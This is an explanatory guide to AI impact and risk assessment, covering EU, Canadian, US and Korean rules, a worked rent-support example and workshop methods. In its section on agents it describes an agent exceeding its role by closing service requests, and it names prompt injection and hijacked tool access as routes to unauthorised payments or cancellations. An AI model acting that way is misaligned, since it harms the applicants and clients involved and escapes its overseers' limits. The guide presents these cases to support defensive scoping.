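# AI risk and impact assessment: building scenarios, managing risk over a system's life, and reviewing the result

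## What an AI impact assessment is and who must do one

An AI impact assessment is a documented process for identifying and judging an AI system's effects on people, groups and society. The people responsible for the system write down whom it could harm or help, how likely and how serious each effect is, and what they will do about it. Governments use these assessments for software that helps decide who gets a benefit or a visa, and banks, hospitals and AI companies write them too. The International Association for Impact Assessment defines impact assessment in general as weighing a proposal's consequences "while there is still an opportunity to modify" it or drop it.

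AI impact assessments have no single agreed form. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) identified 38 practical guides in a 2021 search. Sixteen came from universities, nine from public bodies, and the rest from companies, civil society and standards or professional organisations. Some were short blog posts and others were spreadsheets with scoring criteria. The review found some convergence, but no settled view on what an assessment should contain or how to carry one out. Since then, legislators have begun to settle part of this in law.

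### The basic terms, from a hot-water tank

A family's tank stores water at 65 °C. Water that hot is a *hazard*, a condition or property of a system that can lead to harm. *Harm* is damage to a person, group or society, in this case a scald. A *scenario* describes a chain of events that leads from a starting condition to a harm. For example, a parent leaves the bathroom to answer the door, a two-year-old turns on the hot tap, and the water scalds her hand.

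*Likelihood* is how probable that scenario is over a stated period or number of uses, such as one year in this household. The figure means very little without that period or number. *Severity* is how bad the harm is, including how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. A deep burn can be severe even if it affects only one child, because the scar may be permanent.

The family can fit a valve that mixes in cold water before the tap. The valve is a *safeguard*, a measure meant to prevent a harm, limit it or put it right. Limescale can jam the valve, which is a *failure mode*, a specific way in which a component, process or person fails to do what is needed. The risk that remains with the valve in place is the *residual risk*. The family could also turn the tank down to 45 °C, which would make a scald much less likely but create a new hazard, because Legionella bacteria multiply in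 lukewarm water. Safeguards on AI systems involve the same kind of trade-off. A human check on every automated payment will catch some errors but make everyone wait longer for their money.

### Risk assessment, impact assessment and audit

Suppose a landlord now plans to put the same tank into 400 flats. A *risk assessment* first identifies what could go wrong and then estimates how likely and how severe it is, the two stages described in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026). An engineer could do much of this from the drawings.

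A good impact assessment contains a risk assessment and adds the benefits, the spread of effects across different people, and a decision. In the landlord's case, the assessor has to start from the tenants and establish which of them have small children or poor feeling in their hands, who pays for the valves, who keeps the saving on heating, and whether anybody asked the tenants. The assessment must also cover whether the landlord should go ahead at all.

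An audit compares something with an existing standard. A building inspector, for example, measures the temperature of the tap water and reports whether it complies with the building code. The inspector can also audit the paperwork, including the impact assessment. An audit cannot easily judge a plan for which nobody has yet set a standard, and this is when an impact assessment is most useful. Writers use these terms loosely, though. Irigoyen and colleagues discuss audit schemes as one approach to risk analysis, so readers should check what a document contains before trusting its title.

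### Two roots

The legal duty to assess impacts goes back to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst describes how the model spread to privacy, human rights, data protection, police technology and, in Canada, algorithmic decisions. Private firms have done these assessments for as long as governments have, because courts applied the 1969 act to any project that needed federal money or a federal permit.

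Selbst says an impact assessment has two goals, to make builders think methodically about consequences before changes become expensive and to leave a record of decisions and reasons that outsiders can use. He expects the first goal to fail in firms that care only about compliance, because firms assess the technology they build. He thinks the second goal can justify the requirement whatever a firm's motives are.

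AI impact assessment also draws on human rights practice. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces the European version to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. This advice note for EU-funded researchers has no official force.

The other root is safety engineering, which began with machine failures. In 1949 the US military issued a procedure for analysing failure modes and their effects, and in the early 1960s engineers at Bell Labs drew the first fault trees, for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Engineers in this tradition think in terms of components, probabilities and tolerable residual risk. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, takes its definition of risk from them. SpringLex's *Article 9 Risk management system* reproduces the definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity and closely follows ISO/IEC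 Guide 51, the guide for people who draft product safety standards.

Fault analysis can trace how a jammed valve leads to a burnt hand, but it is poorly suited to harms that arise when every part works as designed, such as when a benefits system accurately applies an unfair rule. Impact assessment is more likely to catch the unfair rule, but it is often vague about how the harm occurs. The AI Act draws on both traditions, in separate articles that make different people responsible.

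### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, the organisation that develops or supplies a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. If a city buys software to score applications to its rent-support scheme, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products.

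Providers come under Article 9, the safety engineering half. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, risk management is a continuous process over the system's whole *lifecycle*, meaning every stage from first idea through design, testing, use and change to retirement. The provider must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
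- estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that show up in data collected after launch;
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

The provider first removes or reduces each risk through design as far as technically feasible, then adds controls for what it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it set beforehand. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 does not define an acceptable level. Article 9 also covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider has little control, for example, over whether a city assigns enough caseworkers to check the scores.

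Article 27 addresses that gap by requiring a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, or FRIA. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* applies this requirement to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for any Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI deploys a high-risk system but does not have to carry out a FRIA.

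Before first use, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of what the provider has disclosed;
- how human oversight will work;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

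The list has no entry for benefits, for alternatives to the system or for a decision on whether to proceed, and it does not expressly require likelihood or severity ratings. Mantelero's advice note adds a four-level rating scale for each right, which has no numeric scores, according to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. Consultation is also optional, since the recital says only that deployers "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the consumer federation CECU, objects to both the limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards. A deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider, and must update its own only when it considers that something has changed.

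None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were running late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Articles 9 and 27 now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and Article 9 applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

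If a system is already in service on the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, so a bank could run an unchanged credit model indefinitely without a FRIA. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The amendment also lets deployers reuse their data protection impact assessment, the older EU privacy assessment for high-risk handling of personal data. They may now refer to it in the FRIA or copy parts of it across. This avoids duplicate work, but anyone checking such a FRIA will need both documents.

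The form is still a draft. On 16 November 2026 the Commission's AI Office published a questionnaire that follows the six items above, with an explanatory notice. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the office is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

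Providers are also waiting for prEN 18228, the European standard meant to spell out risk management. It had not reached public enquiry when ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described it in February. The EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed people who build, sell and use high-risk AI, and its *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that many of them do not know how to assess it systematically.

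### Duties elsewhere, and the voluntary standards

Canada has the longest-running national scheme of this kind. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in effect since April 2019 and covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Before launching a system, the responsible department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions.

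In the directive's text before its latest amendments, the level determined how much outside review a system needed. Level I needed none, Levels II and III needed at least one qualified expert, and Level IV needed at least two, plus approval from the Treasury Board. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

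In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that directs agency management, replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21. Irigoyen and colleagues still list the older memo. Under the newer one, US federal agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memo does not bind private companies.

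South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to companies, but its assessment duty is weak. Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, but under Article 35 they need only make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights in advance. State bodies are to give priority to assessed products, which gives companies a commercial reason to do the assessment.

The remaining frameworks and standards are voluntary. The US standards agency NIST publishes an AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Among the international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system that organisations can seek certification against, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, covers impact assessment. Frontier AI companies mostly write their own rules. In the second *International AI Safety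 Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 such companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

### Who gets to see the result

A *reviewer* is a person or body that judges an assessment it did not write. The reviewer first has to obtain the assessment, and the rules differ more on access than on almost any other point.

| Duty | Who carries it out | Who sees the result |
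|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authorities, on request; no publication |
| AI Act, Article 27 (FRIA) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, certain lenders and insurers | The market surveillance authority; for most public authorities, a summary in a public database |
| Canada's AIA | Federal departments | Anyone, before launch |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | The agency; the public gets an inventory of AI uses |
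| South Korea, Article 35 | Operators of high-impact AI | No duty to publish |
| ISO and NIST | Whoever volunteers | Whoever the organisation chooses, plus the certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 |

In Canada a journalist or a rejected applicant can read the AIA results and, from Level II upward, at least a plain-language summary of the expert review. In the EU deployers send the completed FRIA template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* also requires deployers that must register their use, in practice public authorities, to file a summary of the findings in the EU database. Police, migration and border uses go into a closed section of that database, without the summary.

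Equality bodies and other rights watchdogs can get more documents. Under the July 2026 amendment, they request them through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. They also keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the deployer directly.

So if the invented city denies a tenant rent support, the tenant could read the summary in the database and might get the full FRIA through a freedom-of-information request. Someone who is refused a loan by a private bank can do neither. The bank must send its FRIA to the regulator, but Article 27 does not require it to show the customer.

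## Describing the system and setting the scope

Before looking for what might go wrong, assessors have to agree on what they are assessing. They write a scope statement that sets out the system's purpose, the decision it affects, its boundaries, how people will use and misuse it, whom it affects and what the organisation could do instead. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because assessors don't look for harms outside the boundaries they have set.

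In this invented example, a city's rent-support scheme receives 20,000 applications a year from low-income tenants. Of these, 800 contain a disqualifying error, such as leaving out income from a second job that puts the household over the limit. The city buys a model that flags 2,000 applications for checking, of which 480 contain a disqualifying error and 1,520 do not. The city holds payment on each flagged application until a caseworker decides, and pays the others without this check.

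| Applications per year | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disqualifying error | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Without one | 1,520 | 17,680 | 19,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

About three-quarters of the flags are wrong, but the model still has some value. Caseworkers could expect to find about 480 errors in the 2,000 flagged applications, compared with about 80 in 2,000 applications picked at random.

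### Purpose, decision and boundary

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), Australian officials describe the problem first, without saying how they plan to fix it or how they will use AI. For example, they could write "Caseworkers cannot read 20,000 applications closely, and 800 contain a disqualifying error" instead of "We need a model to check applications." The first description allows several solutions, possibly including a better application form, while the second allows only a model.

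The next step is to describe the decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has departments describe the administrative decision, say whether the system makes it or only contributes to it, and disclose any task the system performs that no human does now. In the rent scheme, the obvious decision is whether an applicant gets support, but the model also affects when the money arrives, which may matter just as much to a tenant whose rent is due on the first of the month.

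The boundary should take in everything that turns the model's output into an effect on somebody:

- the model itself, including the score at which it flags an application;
- the data it reads, and where those data come from;
- the interface, since a bare flag and a flag with a reason may lead caseworkers to act differently;
- the payment system, which holds the money;
- the staff who check the flags, and the time they have for it;
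- the letters and appeals through which an applicant can find out about a mistake and get it corrected.

The same model could be nearly harmless in another city, where a flag only prompted a phone call and payment went ahead, which is a good reason to assess a particular use and not just the model. For this reason, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues built the template in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) around specific uses, after finding that existing reports typically mention use cases only briefly.

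A boundary can also be too wide to be useful. Housing policy, wages and the local rental market all affect the city's tenants, and no assessor could finish a document that covered them all. A workable rule is to follow the system's output until it no longer affects anyone, then list what the boundary leaves out and why.

### Uses, misuse and the people affected

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines intended use as the use for which an organisation designs a system. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend, but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". Such misuse need not be malicious. For example, a caseworker with a long queue may glance at a flagged file and treat the flag as proof.

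But that definition covers only intended users, so the assessor should separately list outsiders, such as a landlord who learns which answers avoid a flag and coaches tenants to give them.

The same draft defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe they are affected. For the rent scheme, this includes many people who will never see the software, such as children in the households waiting for money, landlords waiting for the same money, and any eligible tenants who hear about the delays and never apply. Canadian departments must also consider people whom a system wrongly includes and people it overlooks. In the city, that means 1,520 wrong flags and 320 missed errors.

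A list of roles is still too coarse, because the same delay harms some households more than others. A family with savings can get through a late payment that might put another family in arrears. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method from the European human rights organisation, therefore has assessors record protected characteristics and sources of vulnerability for each group from the start.

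### Alternatives, including no AI

Officials in Canada must say whether they considered a non-automated process, why they preferred automation and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. The Digital Transformation Agency notes that alternatives without AI may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. A team that has already chosen its software can easily fake this part of an assessment by listing "carry on as now" as the only alternative and rejecting it in a sentence.

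The city has better options. Its online form could ask about second jobs and catch some errors before applicants submit them. Caseworkers could check applications at random, which treats everyone alike, but they would have to read about 12,000 files to find the 480 errors that the model finds in 2,000. The city could also keep the model and pay flagged applicants while it checks their applications. This last option needs no new technology, and an assessor who considers only rival products will miss it.

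### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

The standard separates the assessment process from the document. For the process, an organisation writes down when it carries out assessments, who is responsible, who approves them and how it monitors the results. It also sets thresholds for "sensitive" uses, which can do significant harm, and "restricted" uses, which laws, policies or contracts limit. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the organisation should also decide in advance how to escalate such cases. Deciding this fairly is harder once a project has a launch date.

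The standard's example template has headings for:

- the system's description, capabilities, purpose, and intended and unintended uses;
- the data and their quality;
- the algorithms and models;
- the deployment environment, including places, languages and constraints;
- the interested parties;
- benefits and harms;
- the effects of failure and of foreseeable misuse.

Alternatives and appeals don't have their own headings, so a team that fills in only the existing headings could leave out both. The city adds them to its scope statement.

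| Item | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Caseworkers cannot read 20,000 applications closely, and about 800 a year contain a disqualifying error. |
| Purpose of the model | To pick 2,000 applications a year for a caseworker to check. |
| Decisions affected | Whether an applicant gets rent support, and when. |
| Inside the boundary | The model and its flagging score, the data, the caseworker's screen, the hold on payment, the caseworkers and their queue, letters and appeals. |
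| Outside the boundary | The income limit and the amount of support, because the model changes neither. |
| Intended use | A flag prompts a caseworker to read the whole file. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Caseworkers treat a flag as proof. Another department asks for the flagged names to look for fraud. |
| People affected | Applicants and their households, landlords, caseworkers, advice charities, and eligible tenants put off applying. |
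| Alternatives | A better form, random checks, payment during the check, or no change. |
| Expected result | 480 errors found and 320 missed, with 1,520 eligible applicants held up. |
| Not yet known | How long a check takes, and whether some groups get more of the wrong flags. |

### How "the model only recommends" hides the harm

A shorter description could accurately say that the model only recommends applications for checking and that a caseworker makes every decision. If this description sets the scope, the assessor can report that the model sorts 18,160 of 20,000 applications (90.8%) correctly and refuses nobody. The 1,520 wrong flags appear as extra work for caseworkers.

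In the full statement, the same 1,520 applicants are waiting for rent money that the city owes them. Each extra week that the human check takes adds 1,520 household-weeks of delay across the year. A caseworker can clear the flag and release the payment, but cannot undo a late-rent charge or an argument with the landlord. The short version includes the human check as reassurance, although that check is what delays these households' payments.

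The software company could write the short version in good faith, since it has no control over the city's payment rule. But if the city copies that version, nobody assesses the hold on payment, which the city added and the company may not know about. Even Canada's question about people "wrongfully included" would not necessarily help, because an official thinking only of the final decision could honestly answer "little to no impact".

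### Agents: the boundary follows the permissions

An AI agent can use software tools to do things like send emails or update records, so its boundary must include every account and data source it can reach, even those not mentioned in its task. Kumar reports in *The FRIA is coming* that privacy and security teams can usually describe an AI system's model, vendor and intended use, but are much less certain what it can access once someone connects it to email or personnel files. He bases this on months of conversations with these teams, but gives no count.

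Six cyber security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one hypothetical scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account. An assessment that covered only the agent's purchasing advice would miss this risk.

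Harm can also occur without an attacker. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that only drafts replies to service requests. During a surge, it starts closing requests because the ticketing system automatically marks some of them as resolved after certain actions, and some clients get incomplete service. The city's payment hold is similar, because a connected system turns a modest output into a real consequence.

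Suppose the city adds an agent that reads application files and drafts letters, and runs it from an account that can also cancel payments. The scope must then include cancelled payments, because an applicant's uploaded document might contain hidden instructions that the agent follows, an attack called prompt injection. If the city instead gives the agent a read-only account with no access to payments, the scope can leave out cancelled payments. Removing a permission is often easier than assessing its risks. Under the Canadian guide, departments also document the data, tools and actions available to an agent, and reassess the risks when any of these change.

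### When to start, who takes part and how much to do

An organisation should start assessing software it plans to buy before signing the contract, while there is still room for changes. Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, drew on consultations with more than 60 companies for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and found that many struggled to get information from AI suppliers, over whom a buyer has more leverage before it pays. ISO/IEC's draft also recommends reassessing the system when its use, users, data, performance or legal context changes, and the organisation should finish the reassessment before making the change.

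Australian guidance provides for an officer who carries out the assessment, another who approves it and an owner accountable for the system's use. It also suggests recording who can stop the system. These people will not know enough on their own. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* on a trial of its draft tool, participants said that assessing officers "don't know what they don't know". The city should also involve a caseworker, a tenants' adviser, a data specialist, a lawyer and somebody from the payments office, who may be the only person aware that a flag stops payments.

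The same trial gives some idea of the effort involved. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, 21 agencies reported 43 assessments in late 2024. Of these, 22 ended after a short initial check because the risks looked low. Another 14 went further, though none completed every step within the three months. In 23 survey responses, about half the assessments involved four people or fewer, and nearly 90% of respondents finished the form within five working days. One assessment involved more than 20 officials and took over 20 days. About two-thirds of respondents said the tool found risks that their existing processes would have missed, and roughly two in five changed their project as a result.

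Those figures are encouraging for a few days' work, but they come from volunteers describing mostly simple, early-stage projects. The agency also warns that some officials may have rated risky uses as low-risk because they did not understand AI well enough. Any short initial check has this weakness, because the people least able to recognise a risk may decide that no further review is needed. New South Wales has prioritised speed, with a tool that sets the level of oversight automatically and could cut assessments from days to under half an hour, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.

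A half-hour assessment may be enough for software that tidies up meeting notes, but the city should plan for a full assessment of the rent scheme. The scheme uses personal data and influences an administrative decision, either of which would bring it under the Australian government's AI policy. The city would also find it hard to justify a low-risk rating when 1,520 eligible households are waiting for their rent money.

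## Building harm scenarios in workshops

The city has written its scope statement, so it knows whom its rent model affects and what happens to their money during a check. It still has to work out how somebody could be harmed. Organisations often do this in a workshop, where a few people spend an hour or two writing down what might happen. Their notes usually need more work afterwards, because a phrase on a sticky note rarely describes a chain of events.

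### What makes a scenario usable

"The model may be biased" is a typical note. It may well be true, but nobody can act on it, because it leaves open who loses what, and how. A usable scenario has:

- a named person, whose circumstances determine how much the harm matters;
- a starting event that somebody could recognise if it happened;
- every step from that event to the harm;
- at least one point where a particular person could have stopped it.

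Naming the invented person in a scenario helps a group think about specific harms. A group can write "applicants may experience delays" without considering what a delay would do to anyone. If the applicant is a named cleaner with rent due on the first of the month, somebody will ask what her landlord will do if she misses the payment. Writing out every step also shows where the group is guessing. A group that jumps from a wrong flag to an eviction has skipped several people who could have intervened, and has probably overstated the risk.

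In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), workshop participants similarly had to describe each risk well enough for a developer outside the room to understand and fix it. For a companion chatbot, "mental health" was too vague, but a user's "sycophantic" relationship with a chatbot that keeps flattering them was specific enough to suggest a remedy.

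In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people to write short stories with a setting, characters who have motives, and a plot. They wanted the stories to be creative, specific, believable and plausible. A plausible story can still be unlikely. Likelihood ratings come later, and a group that discards unlikely scenarios at this stage may lose some of the most serious ones.

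Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, also list people affected by a system they don't use, along with the expected benefits and ways to measure them. Their checklist for judging whether a scenario is complete includes questions about missing perspectives and knock-on effects, but they have not yet formally tested it with experts. All these criteria are sensible, but none of the three studies tested whether organisations with better scenarios prevent more harm.

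### A scenario for the rent scheme

Denise Hartley and the scheme she applies to are both invented. She cleans offices and rents a flat, where she lives with her two children. Until March she also worked weekends in a bakery. When she gave up that job, her income fell below the scheme's limit. She applied for rent support on 6 May and correctly listed one job. Her next rent is due on 1 June.

The model compares applications with payroll records that reach the city every three months. The latest batch ends in March and still lists her bakery job, so the model flags her for leaving out a second job. The payment system holds her money, and the city tells her in a standard letter that it is processing her application. Her file then waits in the queue for 33 days.

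On 1 June Denise pays half her rent. The landlord adds a late charge of €45, and she takes out a loan to cover the rest. On 8 June a caseworker opens the file and phones Denise, who emails a letter from the bakery that afternoon confirming that she has left. The caseworker clears the flag and the city pays two days later. The city's records show that an eligible applicant received her support, but not the late charge, the loan interest or the fact that her landlord now thinks of her as a late payer.

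| Step | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The model treats an old payroll record as current. | The software company, by having the model check the record's date. |
| The payment system holds the money. | The head of the scheme, by paying applicants during the check. |
| The letter gives no reason for the wait. | The official who drafts the letters, by naming the bakery job and asking for proof. |
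| The file waits for 33 days. | The team leader, by taking files in order of when rent is due. |
| Denise cannot pay her full rent. | A housing officer, by offering an emergency payment, if Denise knows whom to ask. |

Only the first of these fixes is the software company's responsibility. The letter may be the easiest fix, since Denise proved her case in an afternoon once somebody told her what the problem was.

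The 33 days are a guess, because the scope statement lists the length of a check as unknown. The scenario gives the city a reason to find out. It doesn't show how many of the 1,520 wrongly flagged applicants are in Denise's position. It describes only one way the harm could happen, and the city needs other methods to find the others.

### Following the consequences outwards

In a *Futures Wheel*, a group writes a change in the middle of a board and asks what happens next. The answers form a first ring. The group then asks the same question about each answer to get a second ring, and repeats the step for a third. Govers and colleagues had participants finish the wheel before marking each consequence as good, bad or neutral and proposing safeguards.

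A wheel is a good way to find harms that spread beyond the people in a system's records. The city could put "we hold payment on 2,000 applications a year" in the middle. The first ring would include eligible tenants who get their money late, and the second would include landlords who notice that tenants on the scheme sometimes pay late. In the third, some landlords would stop letting to people who need rent support, including people the model never flagged. Denise's scenario ends before any of this happens.

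Risks in the outer rings are also more speculative. Govers and colleagues had outside raters score the plausibility of the chatbot risks on a five-point scale, and the average fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third. For an AI system that helps allocate donor kidneys, third-ring risks averaged only 2.72, though there were just six of them. The chatbot risks were no less severe in the outer rings, so the third ring is still worth considering.

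Under the method's rules, participants add a first-ring consequence only if everyone agrees that it is plausible. This keeps out irrelevant ideas, but it also lets four officials veto a consequence that only the tenants' adviser has seen. The city would do better to mark the idea as disputed and check it.

The wheel also tends to leave out individuals. For example, "less trust in the city" could appear in the third ring of almost any wheel about a public service, but someone still has to work out who stops trusting the city and what they lose.

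### Taking one person's view

In *Empathy Mapping*, the group picks or invents a person whom the system affects and fills in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team do this twice, once for the character its members found easiest to relate to and once for the one they found hardest.

Suppose the city's group maps Denise's neighbour, who is also eligible for support. He hears that Denise's money has stopped and that the city suspects her of hiding a job. He thinks applying will get him investigated, so he doesn't apply. The model never processes his data and the city has no record of him, yet he loses a year's rent support. The scope statement already lists tenants who are put off applying, but it doesn't mention the fear of being investigated.

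However, the neighbour cannot see the 320 errors that the model misses, a leak of payroll data, or a pattern of wrong flags among people with irregular hours. The map is also limited by what the group knows about his life. When Kieslich and colleagues piloted their writing exercise, participants had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves, so the researchers gave each group a main character from its own background. Officials who have never been short of money for rent will have the same difficulty, and a neat template can hide it.

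The ratings do not show which method is better. Chatbot risks from Empathy Mapping scored 4.03 for plausibility and 3.61 for severity, higher than those from any ring of the Futures Wheel or from teams that brainstormed without a method. For the kidney system, though, risks from Empathy Mapping scored 3.30 for severity, against 3.95 for those from the wheel's first ring. Only a few teams used each method, so the difference may reflect who took part.

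### Prompts from a list of known risks

A *risk taxonomy* is a list of known types of risk. The facilitator reads out each heading and asks what it would look like in this system. The AI tool in the study by Govers and colleagues used six headings from a DeepMind taxonomy of risks from language models:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion;
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data;
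- misinformation;
- malicious uses;
- harms from the way people interact with computers;
- environmental and socioeconomic harms.

Some of these headings work well for the rent scheme. "Malicious uses" could remind the group of the landlord who coaches tenants to avoid a flag, and the heading on interaction could remind them of the caseworker who treats a flag as proof. "Misinformation" is of little use because the model only sorts applications. No heading mentions delay, the main harm here. The group could put it under socioeconomic harms, but only if someone had already thought of it.

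Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, object that taxonomies are largely retrospective, organising known risks, and usually leave out the different viewpoints of those affected. A taxonomy is still quick to use, and it makes a group consider subjects it might prefer to avoid. The best time to use it is probably after the group has run out of its own ideas, so that the headings don't determine what people look for.

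Prompts of this kind also produce hazards more readily than scenarios. The tool's instructions specify risks of under ten words and give "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good example. This is much better than the bad example, "Creates bias in the system", but it lacks a person, a starting event and a point where someone could have stepped in.

### Stories from the people affected

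In the methods described so far, the organisation chooses who writes the scenarios, usually its own staff and a few experts. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, object that experts can miss harms outside their experience, and that whoever runs an assessment also decides which harms matter. In their method, *scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning*, many people each write a story about how a technology could affect them, and researchers then sort the stories by the harms in them. Because everyone writes alone, nobody has to wait for a turn to speak or worry about what colleagues will think.

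For the 2023 study, researchers recruited 156 people in the EU: 52 news consumers, 52 technology developers, and 52 journalists and other content creators. Each wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. Participants then explained what could prevent the harm and who should be responsible. Their answers showed where the harm could be stopped, which a usable scenario needs to include. The researchers excluded 20 stories as off-topic and 17 because they suspected AI had written them, leaving 119.

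All three groups wrote about job losses and fake news. News consumers wrote most of the stories about harm to people's well-being, such as depression after online harassment, and developers wrote most of the few stories about hacking. A panel made up only of developers might have identified hacking but largely missed the harm to well-being. Similarly, 106 people in the US wrote about personal chatbots for *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), and the impacts they expected varied with their background and attitude to AI.

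The method has several weaknesses, most of which Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge. Some marginalised people cannot or will not take part, and the news sample was mostly white and well educated. Paying each participant £11 came to about £1,700, and researchers also had to read and code every story. Since 2023, it has probably become harder to tell which stories a person wrote.

Instructions can also steer the results. Before they started, the news participants read that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and inaccuracy then became one of the most common themes. The participants may have thought of it anyway, but the study can't show whether they would have. If the city asks tenants to write about a late payment, they will write about late payments, so it should ask what might happen after they apply.

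Researchers can count how often each harm appears, but the count shows what people are thinking about and should never be used as a likelihood in an assessment. Kieslich and colleagues present the method as an addition to existing assessments and have since published a practical guide to it in *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (2026).

### An experiment with AI in the room

Groups get stuck whichever method they use, and an AI model can keep supplying ideas. Govers and colleagues tested whether this helps in ten workshops with a total of 54 people. Each workshop lasted 105 minutes, and the researchers asked the teams to imagine working for the company developing the system.

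Six teams assessed a companion chatbot for emotional support. Two used the Futures Wheel, two used Empathy Mapping and two used free brainstorming, and one team in each pair had AI assistance. Four teams assessed the kidney system in the same way, but none used free brainstorming.

The AI tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sat beside a shared digital whiteboard. It could give hints, suggest or refine ideas, group notes and look up real incidents. The researchers had it wait for a request, because participants in earlier workshops found automatic suggestions intrusive and one called them "patronising". Five raters then scored each idea. They came from a pool of 90 people whom the researchers recruited online and who worked in law or AI engineering. The average scores for risks were:

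| Measure | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Easy to engage with (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Specific to this use (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
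| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

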